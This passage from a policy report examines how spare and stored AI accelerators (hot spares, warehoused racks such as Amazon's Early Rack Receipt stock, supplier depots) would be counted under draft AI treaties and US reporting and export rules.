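The network can also stop an operator from sharing spares. GPUs in the same Alibaba segment connect through a single layer of switches, while traffic between segments crosses a second layer. A replacement from another segment would therefore lengthen some of the job's connections. But separate reserves need more servers. If eight backups are enough for one segment 99 per cent of the time, about 3.5 of its servers are broken on average. Fifteen segments with eight each have 120 backups, while a shared pool would need only about 70 for the same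 confidence.

Nvidia's 72-GPU racks need larger reserves, and the detailed figures for them come from models such as Meta's. SemiAnalysis' cost example may describe a cluster of these racks, since its 5,184 GPUs would fill exactly 72 of them. It gives a "blast radius" of 64 GPUs, apparently the number that one failure affects. The example's 32 idle GPUs could not replace that many, so its spare level of 0.62 per cent is a poor guide to what a rack-scale cluster needs.

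Spare levels also depend on the kind of work. A cluster that answers users' requests can often keep running with fewer accelerators. Huawei's *ReviveMoE*, for example, serves mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialised sub-networks and use only a few for each word. When an accelerator fails, the system moves its requests to others and uses copies of the lost sub-networks if it has them. Otherwise, it can reassign a working accelerator or do without the lost sub-networks. In tests, losing one thirty-second of the sub-networks barely affected accuracy. On 80 accelerators, recovery took 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 seconds for a full restart.

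A serving cluster can keep running even if a failed accelerator stays out of use. An operator would therefore have a weaker case for declaring a 10 per cent reserve for a serving cluster than for a training cluster. The operator might still want some spare capacity to keep response times down when demand is high.

The output lost to idle chips sets a loose upper limit on hot spares. In SemiAnalysis' example, a cluster from a top-rated provider loses 12.9 per cent of its potential output to downtime and 0.62 per cent to idle spares. Even if more spares could eliminate all the downtime, leaving more than about 13.5 per cent of the cluster idle would lose more output than it saved. For a lower-rated provider, downtime takes 27.7 per cent, so the limit is about twice as high. These limits assume that spares do no work while they wait, but many spares do.

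### What hot spares do while they wait

ByteDance's standbys sit idle until a machine fails. SemiAnalysis describes several arrangements for rented servers. A customer can leave some idle, or run lower-priority jobs on them and stop those jobs when the main job needs a replacement. The provider can also supply a replacement from its own pool, but the customer then depends on the provider having one free. Such a spare belongs to no particular customer's cluster, so separate declarations by each customer could miss it.

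Alibaba has published the most detail on lending out reserved capacity. In *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed six months of records from an Alibaba cluster with 155,410 GPUs, used by 81 internal departments. The departments reserve more GPUs than they normally need, partly to replace failed ones and partly for busy hours and special events. The records exclude the training of Alibaba's largest models, which runs on dedicated clusters, so they provide little information on spares for the biggest jobs.

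Under Alibaba's scheme, a department can mark a reserved task as "Standby" and receive a rebate. The system then stops sending requests to the task and pauses its main program, but keeps the rest of its software loaded. A low-priority job uses the GPUs at a discount. When the department wants them back, the system signals the job to save its work and release the GPUs within 60 seconds. This took 13 seconds on average, and the system had to forcibly remove fewer than 5 per cent of the low-priority jobs.

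Borrowers used 90 per cent of the standby GPU time. Standby capacity peaked around midnight at up to 10,000 GPU-hours. If that figure covers a single hour, it is equivalent to 10,000 GPUs, or about 6 per cent of the fleet. But it includes GPUs that departments reserve for daytime demand, so the 6 per cent is not a spare ratio.

The scheme, together with better scheduling, raised the share of GPUs allocated to jobs from 68 to 93 per cent. If a declaration counted only allocated GPUs, Alibaba's total would have risen by 37 per cent with no new hardware. Counting installed GPUs would avoid this, as well as disputes over whether a sleeping task is using its GPUs.

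Spares can also be the worst machines in the cluster. In the 63-server cluster, operators assigned small single-server jobs to servers they suspected of slowing down large jobs, to keep them out of those jobs. Three servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions over 73 days and 224 multi-server sessions. Suspected servers often filled the three places outside the 60-server job, so the large jobs ran on nearly the same servers every time.

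That cluster has a nominal spare ratio of 4.8 per cent, but replacing a failed server might have meant bringing back one that the operators distrusted. A declaration would still have to include the GPUs in the distrusted servers, because they work well enough for small jobs.

IBM's monitoring software runs light health checks across the cluster and runs the most thorough ones only on servers with unoccupied GPUs. The thorough checks sometimes find faults that the light ones miss. If an inspector finds a buffer server busy, it could therefore be running a diagnostic program.

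Operators also need spare capacity for planned maintenance. In June 2024 Meta described how it takes a small group of servers out of service, applies all the waiting updates and moves on to the next group, while the other servers stay available. Larger groups mean fewer interruptions to training but more capacity out of use at once, and Meta chooses the size with its AI teams. It keeps separate buffers for maintenance and for failures, and maintenance stops automatically if either runs out. Meta gives no percentage for either buffer. If another company declared only a combined figure for both, an inspector who compared it with the failure rate alone would think it too high.

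Low utilisation doesn't identify a spare either, because many GPUs in ordinary use would look idle if measured only by their activity. Delta's H100s were busy 41 per cent of the time on average and its A100s 51 per cent. At Alibaba, the GPUs that answer live requests typically used 6 per cent of their computing units.

### Cold spares

The evidence on cold spares is indirect. None of the operators in the table reports how many boxed accelerators, boards or trays it keeps. This is the most serious gap in the data for a treaty, because cold spares are the ones that a count of installed chips leaves out.

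IBM's account suggests that the supplier holds much of the spare stock. If the vendor repairs or replaces most failed GPU boards, IBM needs few spare boards of its own and can rely on its buffer of working servers while it waits.

The IBM figures also show that the number of spares needed depends heavily on the unit of replacement. The earlier estimate of 800 cold spares for 100,000 accelerators assumed that each failure used up one accelerator, but each board on Vela holds eight. If 2 per cent of servers needed a new board each month and repairs took a month, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have an average of 250 boards out for repair. Allowing for chance variation in failures, the reserve would be about 287 boards with 2,300 GPUs, a spare ratio of 2.2 per cent. This estimate is somewhat high for that crash rate, because some of IBM's crashes came from memory modules or links and did not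 require a new board.

SemiAnalysis uses "cold" for when the job waits, typically for hours or days, while someone, usually the provider, repairs or replaces the failed server. Replacing a server within hours requires parts on site or close by, so providers who promise this probably have local stock. The size of this stock depends on how many customers it serves and how quickly the manufacturer refills it.

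Procurement contracts could provide better numbers. Buyers of government supercomputers often require the supplier to keep spare parts on site. If a contract required enough parts to last two weeks, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators with a 9 per cent annual failure rate would need about 350 spare accelerators, before any margin for chance. If the supplier replaced whole boards, the same failures could require up to eight times as many. Commercial operators have similar support agreements with their server makers but rarely publish them. An inspector with access to one could compare the promised stock with the stock in the storeroom and with the number of failed parts the operator had returned.

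## Company records and reporting on chips stored before installation

Operators publish almost nothing about their cold spares, but journalists have reported much larger stores of new accelerators waiting for electricity. In the clearest case, Amazon Web Services (AWS) expected to receive billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks a month and has kept some of them in warehouses. These racks are uninstalled stock rather than spares, but an inspector in the warehouse might not be able to tell the difference.

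### Amazon's Early Rack Receipt

In October 2026 Business Insider reported on internal Amazon emails and a recording of a staff meeting. *Amazon’s $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026) summarises the emails. Under a new process called Early Rack Receipt, AWS takes racks before their final deployment. In August it expected about $5 billion worth of GB300 racks. Dell, which builds these Nvidia systems, lists 72 GPUs per rack. One email contained a forecast of another $3 billion worth every month "for the foreseeable future". Some AWS sites had room for more racks but not enough power to turn them on, so finished racks went to intermediate warehouses.

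Suppliers used to own this stock until the finished racks reached a data centre, when ownership passed to AWS, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout*. AWS now takes and pays for the racks earlier because scarce hardware might otherwise go to another buyer, as SecurityDog (2026) explains on a German technology forum in *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?*

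Amazon did not deny storing the racks. A spokesperson said the company regularly keeps finished hardware near the sites where it will go, and called this "best business practice", but rejected the idea that Amazon as a whole lacks a plan for installing the racks. The emails contained a narrower complaint, that at least one AWS team had no clear forecast for installing its racks in data centres. Both could be true, since one team may have no date for its racks while the company expects to find power for them somewhere.

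### From dollars to accelerators

The emails give values, and Amazon does not publish what it pays for a rack. Two other prices give a rough range.

The higher price comes from the black market. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the American price. That implies an American price of $570,000 to $680,000. If a server holds eight GPUs, the usual number, each GPU costs $71,000 to $85,000, including its share of the rest of the server. The B300 is the same generation as the GPUs in the GB300 rack.

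*Amazon to offload $8B worth of AI chips, lease them back* (Deutscher, 2026) gives a much lower price. The cloud company Modal estimates that a Grace Blackwell unit, which combines two GPUs with one ordinary processor, costs $60,000 to $70,000, or $30,000 to $35,000 per GPU. The 36 units in a rack would therefore cost $2.2 million to $2.5 million, not including switches, cooling and cabling. At the server price, the same rack would cost $5.1 million to $6.1 million.

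| Amazon's GB300 racks | Value | GPUs, at the server price | GPUs, at the unit price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in August | $5 billion | 59,000–71,000 | 143,000–167,000 |
| Expected each month afterwards | $3 billion | 35,000–42,000 | 86,000–100,000 |
| In storage if every rack waits three months | $9 billion | 106,000–127,000 | 257,000–300,000 |
| All receipts to the end of November | $14 billion | 165,000–198,000 | 400,000–467,000 |

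The true numbers probably lie between the two columns, because the unit price leaves out much of the rack and the server price reflects a recent jump in costs. Liu, in *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable*, attributes that jump to shortages of memory chips and other components. In August, Amazon agreed to buy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs through 2028, according to Deutscher. Spread evenly, that is about 70,000 a month, which falls between the two monthly estimates. This is only a rough check, because the deal includes later and probably more expensive chips, and Early Rack Receipt may cover only some of the deliveries.

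None of the values in the emails is the amount in storage. That depends on how long the racks wait:

value in storage = value received per month × average wait in months

If every rack waited one month, Amazon would have about $3 billion worth of racks in its warehouses at any time, or $9 billion worth if every rack waited three months. Racks that go straight into a data hall reduce the average wait. The $14 billion in the last row is the most Amazon could have been storing under this process by the end of November, assuming the August forecasts were right and AWS had installed nothing.

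Even the low estimate for August alone, 59,000 GPUs, is far more than repairs would justify. Repairs that take 90 days require a spare ratio of 2.3 per cent, so 59,000 spares would be enough for clusters totalling about 2.5 million GPUs.

### New stock and spares in the same warehouse

An inspector can partly tell spares from new capacity by how the chips are packaged. Operators usually repair a rack by replacing a tray or board, so a warehouse full of complete racks suggests new capacity. But a technician who needs a tray can take one from a stored rack. If AWS did this regularly, the same rack would be both uninstalled stock and a source of spares, and AWS could choose which to declare it as.

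Purchase records could in many cases show whether stored chips are spares or stock for a new data hall. Stock for a new hall should have a destination and an expected date for power, while spares should match a model that the operator already runs. But at least one AWS team had racks with no clear date, so a missing date would not prove that an operator was hiding something.

How long the racks stay in storage is also informative, because new racks lose value quickly. 龙 assumes an economic life of five years in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A three-month wait is 5 per cent of that life, or about $450 million for $9 billion of racks. An operator therefore has a strong reason to install new stock as soon as it can, whereas spares are supposed to stay in storage until something breaks. If the same racks stayed in a warehouse while the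 operator opened new halls and filled them with later deliveries, an inspector could reasonably ask why.

AWS's shortage of power also shows a weakness in any rule that counts installed chips. Some of its sites had floor space, so the company could have installed the racks and left them switched off. Those chips would have been counted without adding any usable capacity. Chips left in a warehouse a few miles away would not be counted, although either group could start work as soon as power arrived.

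### Zitron's estimate for the whole industry

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company's biggest difficulty was a shortage of power rather than a glut of computing capacity, and that it might have chips in inventory that it could not plug in. He did not say how many.

Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and persistent critic of the AI boom, argues in *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026) that Nvidia's growth comes almost entirely from speculative orders by cloud companies that take years to install the GPUs. He estimates that more than $200 billion worth of GPUs are in warehouses.

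Much of Zitron's evidence concerns Microsoft. Working with the Guardian and a source who knew Microsoft's GPU capacity, he found that the company had about 2.2 million AI chips. He calculated from the mix of GPUs in operation that the chips accounted for about 2 gigawatts of capacity. Bloomberg then reported that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts were mainly for AI chips. Microsoft had said it was adding about a gigawatt a quarter, and Zitron concludes that it misled the public and that most of its GPUs are in storage.

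The two reports support each other on how much AI hardware Microsoft runs, but they don't show how much it has bought, so the number of chips in storage can't be calculated from them. Zitron also could not establish whether the 2.2 million included chips set aside for OpenAI. The missing gigawatts could also have gone to servers with conventional processors, which would not require any GPUs to be in storage. Microsoft runs a large cloud business on these processors, and the infrastructure expert Alistair Speirs told Bloomberg that newer AI tools use more of them as well.

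Two gigawatts for 2.2 million chips is 0.9 kilowatts per chip, whereas the site with 5,000 H100s that Scher and Thiergart describe needs about 1.2 kilowatts per chip. The gap is more likely to come from different ways of measuring than from idle chips, since Zitron based his calculation on GPUs in operation and may have left out cooling and other equipment. Some of the chips could still be idle, because at 1.2 kilowatts each, 2 gigawatts would run about 1.7 million chips and leave half a million without power.

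Zitron's industry total is more plausible than his explanation for it. At the two prices used for Amazon's racks, $200 billion buys between 2.4 and 6.7 million GPUs. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are more than twice as fast as an H100, so if most of the stock is Blackwell, it represents at least 5 to 13 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that chips start running three to six months after they are sold, which implies that 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents were not yet running at the end of 2025. Companies bought many more chips in 2026. Because sales are growing so quickly, ordinary delays could produce a stock as large as the one Zitron describes.

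By the same arithmetic, the share of "recent" chips that are not yet running depends heavily on how long a period "recent" covers. With a six-month delay, none of the chips sold in the past six months are running, even if nothing unusual has happened. For half of all chips sold by the end of 2025 to be out of use, the delay would have to be about eight months, assuming sales earlier in the year ran at a similar pace. Eight months is longer than either of Epoch AI's assumptions but much shorter than "years".

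Normal installation times, which CoreWeave had cut to weeks by late 2025, are evidence against Zitron's explanation. But installation can't start until the building is finished and has power, which can take far longer. Prasad Kalyanaraman, who runs AWS's infrastructure, told staff that Amazon was paying to house plumbers and electricians in West Texas for two or three years until projects were finished. 龙 also reports that by April 2026 about half of the American data centres due to start that year faced cancellation or delay. A company that timed its orders to an opening date could easily hold racks for a year if the opening slipped by a year. Long waits are therefore believable for some racks, but Zitron's explanation holds only if they are typical.

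Rental prices do not settle whether chips are sitting in storage. Renting a B200, another Blackwell GPU, cost $6.01 an hour in October 2026, 40 per cent more than in January. 龙 takes the rise as a sign that chips with power are scarce while others sit in boxes. Strong demand would also raise prices if every chip were running.

### Unsold servers

Vendors also hold new chips, and their stock seems to have grown late in 2026. In November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply" that had appeared in the preceding weeks. Rental prices had been close to their record a month earlier. A declaration that covered only data centre operators would have missed these servers, even though a buyer with available power could have used them.

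New American export controls may be one reason chips are held in storage. Nvidia stopped server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it and its partners worked out how to comply, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia*. Servers meant for those countries would stay with whoever held them when shipments stopped, which could be Nvidia, a server maker or a distributor, possibly in a different country from the intended buyer.

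The rules may also have pushed used or surplus hardware onto the market. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale after a US rule aimed at remote access to restricted chips. The firm GPU Mart attributed the surge in sales to the rule. A vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians.

A few thousand B300s are few compared with Amazon's monthly deliveries, but they are harder to trace. Amazon has purchase records, auditors and a known supplier. A Shenzhen dealer selling banned servers has good reason to leave no record, so neither Nvidia's accounts nor a server maker's would show what the dealer has in stock. To find out, an investigator would have to start with the last legal buyer and ask where the servers went.

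### What company accounts can reveal

Public accounts record money and ownership, but rarely the number of chips or where they are. This makes them less useful to a treaty inspector, even though large companies must publish them and auditors check them.

For buyers, the relevant entry is often "construction in progress", which covers assets paid for but not yet in use. Most uninstalled AI hardware goes there, according to 龙, and depreciation starts only when it enters service. The entry also includes unfinished buildings and electrical equipment. Zitron cites more than $374 billion of construction in progress. If his $200 billion of GPUs were all part of that sum, they would make up more than half of it. A reader of the accounts could not confirm or rule this out without a breakdown by type of asset.

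Vendors record stored chips as inventory. Suppose a server maker reports $10 billion of inventory and an eight-GPU server costs it $500,000 to build. The company has 80,000 GPUs in finished AI servers if those servers make up half of the inventory, but only 16,000 if they make up a tenth. The rest could be memory, cables, ordinary servers or half-built machines. Companies often split inventory into raw materials, work in progress and finished goods, which narrows the range but still mixes AI servers with other products. Nvidia's inventory may also include chips that are waiting for memory or packaging and could not yet run in a data centre.

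Changes in ownership can also move chips from one company's accounts to another's while the chips stay where they are. Before Early Rack Receipt, a finished rack waiting for an Amazon data centre belonged to the supplier and appeared in the supplier's inventory, but now it belongs to Amazon. If the rack stays in the same warehouse, the supplier's stock falls and Amazon's uninstalled stock rises, but the number of idle accelerators does not change. Someone comparing the two companies' accounts could mistake this for many new deliveries.

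Published accounts can help inspectors find contradictions in an operator's declarations. Suppose an operator declared that it had installed all its new chips, but its accounts showed construction in progress growing by tens of billions of dollars while depreciation barely changed. Inspectors would have grounds to ask for details. They could then check internal records such as invoices, delivery notes and the asset register, which should give quantities and often serial numbers. Inspectors would learn far more about stored chips under a treaty that gave them access to these records than under one that relied on published accounts.

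### Amazon's sale and leaseback

Chips can change owners even after installation. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon was negotiating to sell about $8 billion of Grace Blackwell chips to a special purpose vehicle, a company set up for a single transaction. The vehicle would borrow money, sell up to 10 per cent of its equity to outside investors and lease the chips back to Amazon. The sale would remove the chips from Amazon's balance sheet, and Amazon would own no shares in the vehicle.

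Deutscher estimates that the deal covers 114,000 to 133,000 Grace Blackwell units. Each unit has two GPUs, so the total would be about 229,000 to 267,000 GPUs.

龙 points out that Amazon's expected receipts for August and September also add up to $8 billion, and hints that the company may be selling the racks it cannot plug in. But the Financial Times' sources said that the chips in the sale were already in use, at more than ten data centres in five states according to 龙 and at five data centres according to Deutscher. The equal sums are so probably a coincidence, although money from the sale could help to pay for new racks.

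It is difficult to decide who should declare these chips. A special purpose vehicle often has no employees, and this one would own around a quarter of a million GPUs without handling them. If only owners had to declare, the duty would fall on a company with no staff to count the chips or let an inspector in. Amazon would report the chips, as it does now, under a rule that covered only holders, but the declaration would not show who could take them back if Amazon stopped paying. Requiring the holder to report the chips and name their owner would address both problems.

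### Known owners and unknown locations

The best public estimates show that AI chips are much easier to trace to an owner than to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's figures for 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million belong to owners in China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners. Facilities that Epoch AI has located account for only about 3 million chips, or 15 per cent of the total.

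Koopmanschap and Barten call these units "chips", but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. The total matches Epoch AI's estimate, in H100-equivalents, of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025, and a count of physical chips would match that estimate only by chance. The total is also a year out of date. Amazon's expected 2026 deliveries would by themselves add several hundred thousand H100-equivalents.

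Epoch AI looked only for large facilities that it could check against public sources, so a determined search could find more than the 15 per cent it located. Its search left about 17 million H100-equivalents with no public location. The 4 to 8 million that were probably not yet running at the end of 2025 would make up a quarter to a half of these. Some were in transit or in data halls under construction. Others were in warehouses, which lack the cooling equipment that makes a data centre recognisable in satellite images.

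## What draft agreements and reporting rules say about stored chips

Public sources give no location for most AI chips, so an agreement would have to rely on their holders for that information. Draft treaties that list individual chips would cover nearly all stored chips, while rules that count large clusters would miss most of them.

Five cases show where each text draws the line:

- a hot spare in a rack
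- an unpowered, disconnected server in the same building
- a boxed eight-GPU board in the operator's warehouse
- the same kind of board in a supplier's depot
- a new rack in a warehouse, waiting for its data centre to get power

### Whether boxed chips form a cluster

The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues applies mainly to "covered chip clusters", which are sets of AI chips or networked clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as networked if they have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, work together on a job, or are in the same place.

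The draft treaty's wording suggests that boxed chips can count as a cluster even though they have no network. One of its examples of a cluster is three eight-GPU H100 servers in the same building, whether or not anyone has connected them. Another clause lets small groups of chips stay outside declared facilities only if nobody has "aggregated or networked" them above the threshold, so gathering chips above that threshold is enough to end the exemption. A state might still argue that boxed chips are not a cluster, because the commentary on the draft describes clusters as sets of interconnected chips. Some declared chips may also be switched off under the draft, because the operator has to power down chips if inspectors cannot verify what they are doing. Inspectors then keep checking that the chips stay off.

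The better reading is therefore that boxed chips in one place form a cluster. Adding the words "whether or not powered or connected" to the definition would remove the doubt. The drafters would also need to say how close together the chips must be. Two servers in one building are clearly in the same place, but chips in a storeroom across the road may not be in the same place as those in the data hall.

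Whether a single board counts as a cluster depends on the chip. A board with eight H100s is 8 H100-equivalents, so a warehouse could hold two without having a cluster, but not three. An operator with 40 small depots and two boards in each would have 640 H100s outside the register. Newer chips remove this gap. Blackwell GPUs are more than twice as fast as an H100, so one eight-GPU board exceeds the threshold, and a new 72-GPU rack is at least nine times the threshold.

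### Inventories, transfers and destruction in the MIRI draft

States would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find their clusters, move them into declared facilities and send a register to the treaty's technical body. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. States would update it at least every 90 days. They would have to declare a warehouse full of spare chips as a facility or move the chips to a declared one.

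Many depots would be poorly suited to being declared facilities. The draft asks states to avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers, but depots that repair every kind of server routinely store them together. The technical body could also order a state to use fewer sites if there were too many to monitor, so a supplier with dozens of local depots might have to stop keeping AI chips in most of them.

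Under a separate article, monitors would track newly made chips from the factory until they are installed in a declared cluster. This applies to any number of chips, including a single new board at a supplier or a new rack waiting for power. The 120-day inventory would cover racks already in a warehouse when the treaty took effect. The treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, could also limit annual chip production to a level that allows for replacing old chips and some growth, but not for stockpiling.

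The rule on transfers would cause operators the most trouble. States would have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips and get the technical body's approval. The exception for safety or security emergencies does not cover a broken server. Operators can't give notice of a failure before it happens, so a broken accelerator would wait two weeks before leaving for repair. Notice for the return trip could run during the repair, so a 30-day repair would take 44 days. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators with a 9 per cent annual failure rate would then need about 1,160 cold spares instead of 800. Operators would therefore have a good reason under the treaty to hold almost half as many spares again. Standing approval for shipments between a data centre and a named depot would avoid the delay.

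Groups of chips below the threshold can stay outside declared facilities, but states must not rotate them among sites "to defeat monitoring" or split a cluster to get below the threshold. Both bans depend on intent, which is hard to judge for spares because operators send them wherever equipment breaks. An inspector who found the same boards at a different depot each month would need the repair records to tell maintenance from evasion.

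Broken, surplus and retired chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction, so an operator could not write off chips that still work and keep them. Anyone who wanted to salvage parts would need permission, which could be awkward for a depot that repairs one board with components from another.

### Registers of every chip

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches an agreement that covers all five cases without needing to define a cluster. States would report the existence, location and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip. They would keep data-centre chips in factories, data centres, storage facilities or facilities that destroy chips, or in transit between these for a limited time. Baker offers the sketch to show that methods from nuclear arms control could work for chips, not as a policy recommendation.

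Allowing boxed chips to be stored only in declared warehouses makes violations easier to prove, because keeping one in an undeclared warehouse is a violation whatever its owner intended to do with it.

The list has some gaps. A depot that keeps boards on shelves is a storage facility, but a workshop that repairs them does not clearly fit any category. The sketch also sets no time limit on transit. Even with a limit, an operator could keep chips out of inspectors' reach by shipping them again as soon as they arrived. Baker suggests a minimum stay at each site, so that a warehouse cannot claim to have just sent away the chips that an inspector asks to see. A minimum stay would delay urgent replacements unless spares were exempt.

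Baker also proposes an alternative to having inspectors watch chips being destroyed. Owners would first store the chips for a fixed period, long enough to make them obsolete. This would create a new group of stored chips, which would work for at least part of that period and would need to be declared.

Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler registry, which they think governments could set up in less than a year. Owners or data centre operators would tell a central regulator which chips they own and where those chips are, and the entry would be updated with each sale. The registry would include boxed boards, but a chip can move from a warehouse to a rack without a sale, so owners would have to report moves too.

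Scher and Thiergart's narrower plan for the near future would have states report which data centres contain AI chips, count the chips there and keep the list up to date. It would leave out boards and racks stored elsewhere, such as in warehouses, at least until tracking from the factory covered them.

Any such register needs a way to check its entries. Baker takes one from a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which inspectors pick identifiers at random and ask to see those chips. This method works for a boxed chip as long as the register lists it.

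*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a registry of transactions instead. Producers, sellers and resellers of state-of-the-art chips would report each transfer to it. The registry would include a chip that its buyer had left in a box, but would not show whether the chip was running. A manufacturer's unsold stock might not appear, and it is unclear whether sending a board away for repair would count as a transfer.

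### Rules for large clusters

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets a much higher threshold. Only organisations that owned or used computing power equal to thousands of high-end AI chips would make declarations. A register of individual chips would be optional.

The threshold applies to all the chips one organisation controls, even if they are in many places. Owners would also declare "large, decentralized quantities of AI compute". That phrase could include boxed chips, since an owner could install them and use them to break the agreement. It could also mean only working chips spread over many small sites.

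The choice of reading affects operators and suppliers differently. An operator with 100,000 running accelerators is far above the threshold, so on the broad reading it would also declare its 800 cold spares. If a supplier owned only those 800 accelerators, neither company would have to declare them. Baker and colleagues recognise a similar problem with violations that are each too small to matter but add up to a large one. They suggest setting a lower threshold for each part of the system, such as half the overall figure.

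A rule proposed in the Federal Register in September 2024 shows how a cluster count would work in practice. Under the proposal, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, companies would have reported quarterly on computing clusters whose machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits per second and could together perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 101,000 H100s at the chip's 16-bit rate or 51,000 at its 8-bit rate, and the rule did not specify which rate to use. Even the lower figure is thousands of times MIRI's threshold.

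The rule used the cluster's theoretical maximum speed, so hot spares in such a cluster would have counted, but boxed chips would not have, because they were not connected. An operator with 45,000 connected H100s would have been below the threshold at either rate, even with another 10,000 in storage. Connecting those 10,000 would have taken the cluster over the threshold at the 8-bit rate.

The rule could still have covered some stored chips, because companies also had to report clusters they intended to acquire or build within six months. A new rack with an installation date could therefore have appeared in a report indirectly, as part of a planned cluster. The racks for which one AWS team had no clear date might not have appeared, and ordinary spares would not have.

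The executive order behind the rule required companies to report where each cluster was and how much computing power it had. The rule's list of required questions covered AI models, their security and their safety tests. BIS could also have asked about chips, but the rule did not require it to.

BIS had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The rule is now useful mainly as an example of how a government might define a cluster.

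### American rules for exported chips

US export rules come closer to counting stored chips, but only outside the United States. BIS knows from licences and export filings how many chips a foreign buyer was due to receive over the years, but not how many the buyer has now. Ordinary exporters do not have to keep inventory logs, as Avellar and Grunewald explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). "Data Center Validated End Users", foreign operators that BIS has approved in advance to receive chips, must keep them, and they report to BIS twice a year. A full inventory of a data centre would include unpowered servers, but it might not include chips in a warehouse in another town or at a supplier's depot.

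The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, could extend inventories to many more exported chips. It would require a way to check whether exported chips had been illegally diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would let the Commerce Department choose among about four methods. One is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved destination. Another uses signals to and from the chip to locate it.

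Whether the law reached stored chips would depend largely on Commerce's choice. Inspectors can count boxed chips, but a chip must be switched on to respond to a signal. Avellar and Grunewald warn that checks based on signal delay reveal little about chips while they are being shipped or warehoused. An inventory also has a gap, because a supplier's depot may not be the approved destination.

In mid-November 2026 the act was one of three chip-security bills that Congress might include in its annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia, a member, had privately told Congressman Bill Foster that it could meet them. If industry objections led Commerce to choose inventories instead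 of signals, the law would cover more stored chips. It would still apply only to chips in foreign countries, so it would not cover chips stored in a Texas warehouse.

### The five cases compared

| Text | Hot spare | Unpowered server on site | Boxed board, operator's warehouse | Board, supplier's depot | New rack awaiting power | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Covered | Covered | Covered if the site has more than 16 H100-equivalents | Covered if new, or if the site has more than 16 H100-equivalents | Covered | Article II(16): chips in the same place form a cluster. Article VI(1): monitors track new chips until installation |
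| Baker | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | States report the location of every cutting-edge AI chip |
| Scher and Thiergart, full registry | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Owners or operators register their chips and where they are |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Covered | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Covered | Producers, sellers and resellers report transfers |
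| Baker and colleagues | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Owners declare large clusters or "large, decentralized quantities" |
| Proposed US rule, Federal Register | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear | Section 702.7(a)(1): connected machines, and plans for the next six months |
| US rule for Data Center Validated End Users | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Inventory logs and twice-yearly reports |
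| Chip Security Act, March 2026 version | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Commerce chooses the method of checking |

The table assumes that the operator's main cluster is above any threshold in the text. The last two rows apply only to chips outside the United States.

All eight texts cover hot spares, and they differ only on chips that are not running. Chips in the supplier's depot are the hardest case. Only two of the texts cover the depot without conditions, and even the MIRI draft could miss a few older boards there.

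### Counting chips or counting clusters

The best argument for counting every chip is that the total can then be compared with production. Scher and Thiergart reason that governments can rule out a secret AI project if nearly all chips are accounted for and verifiably doing something else. A count of running chips alone cannot support that conclusion, because at the end of 2025 it would have left 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents unexplained even if every operator had been honest. Inspectors could not have told ordinary stock from a hidden cluster. If declarations also include stored chips, any large gap between the total and production is a reason to investigate. The total would also be the same whether AWS kept its unpowered racks in a data hall or a warehouse.

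Counting clusters takes much less work than keeping a register of individual chips. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in its proposed rule, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies. With a 9 per cent annual failure rate, a register of 10 million accelerators would have to cover up to 900,000 faults a year, or about 2,500 a day, and many of them would require a chip to be moved. Large operators already keep serial numbers in their asset registers, so software could send most of the updates. Small resellers and repair shops would find it harder to report these changes.

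Counting chips also adds places to inspect. Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide, compared with about 2,900 inspections a year by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors could manage that many data centres, but the estimates do not include warehouses and depots.

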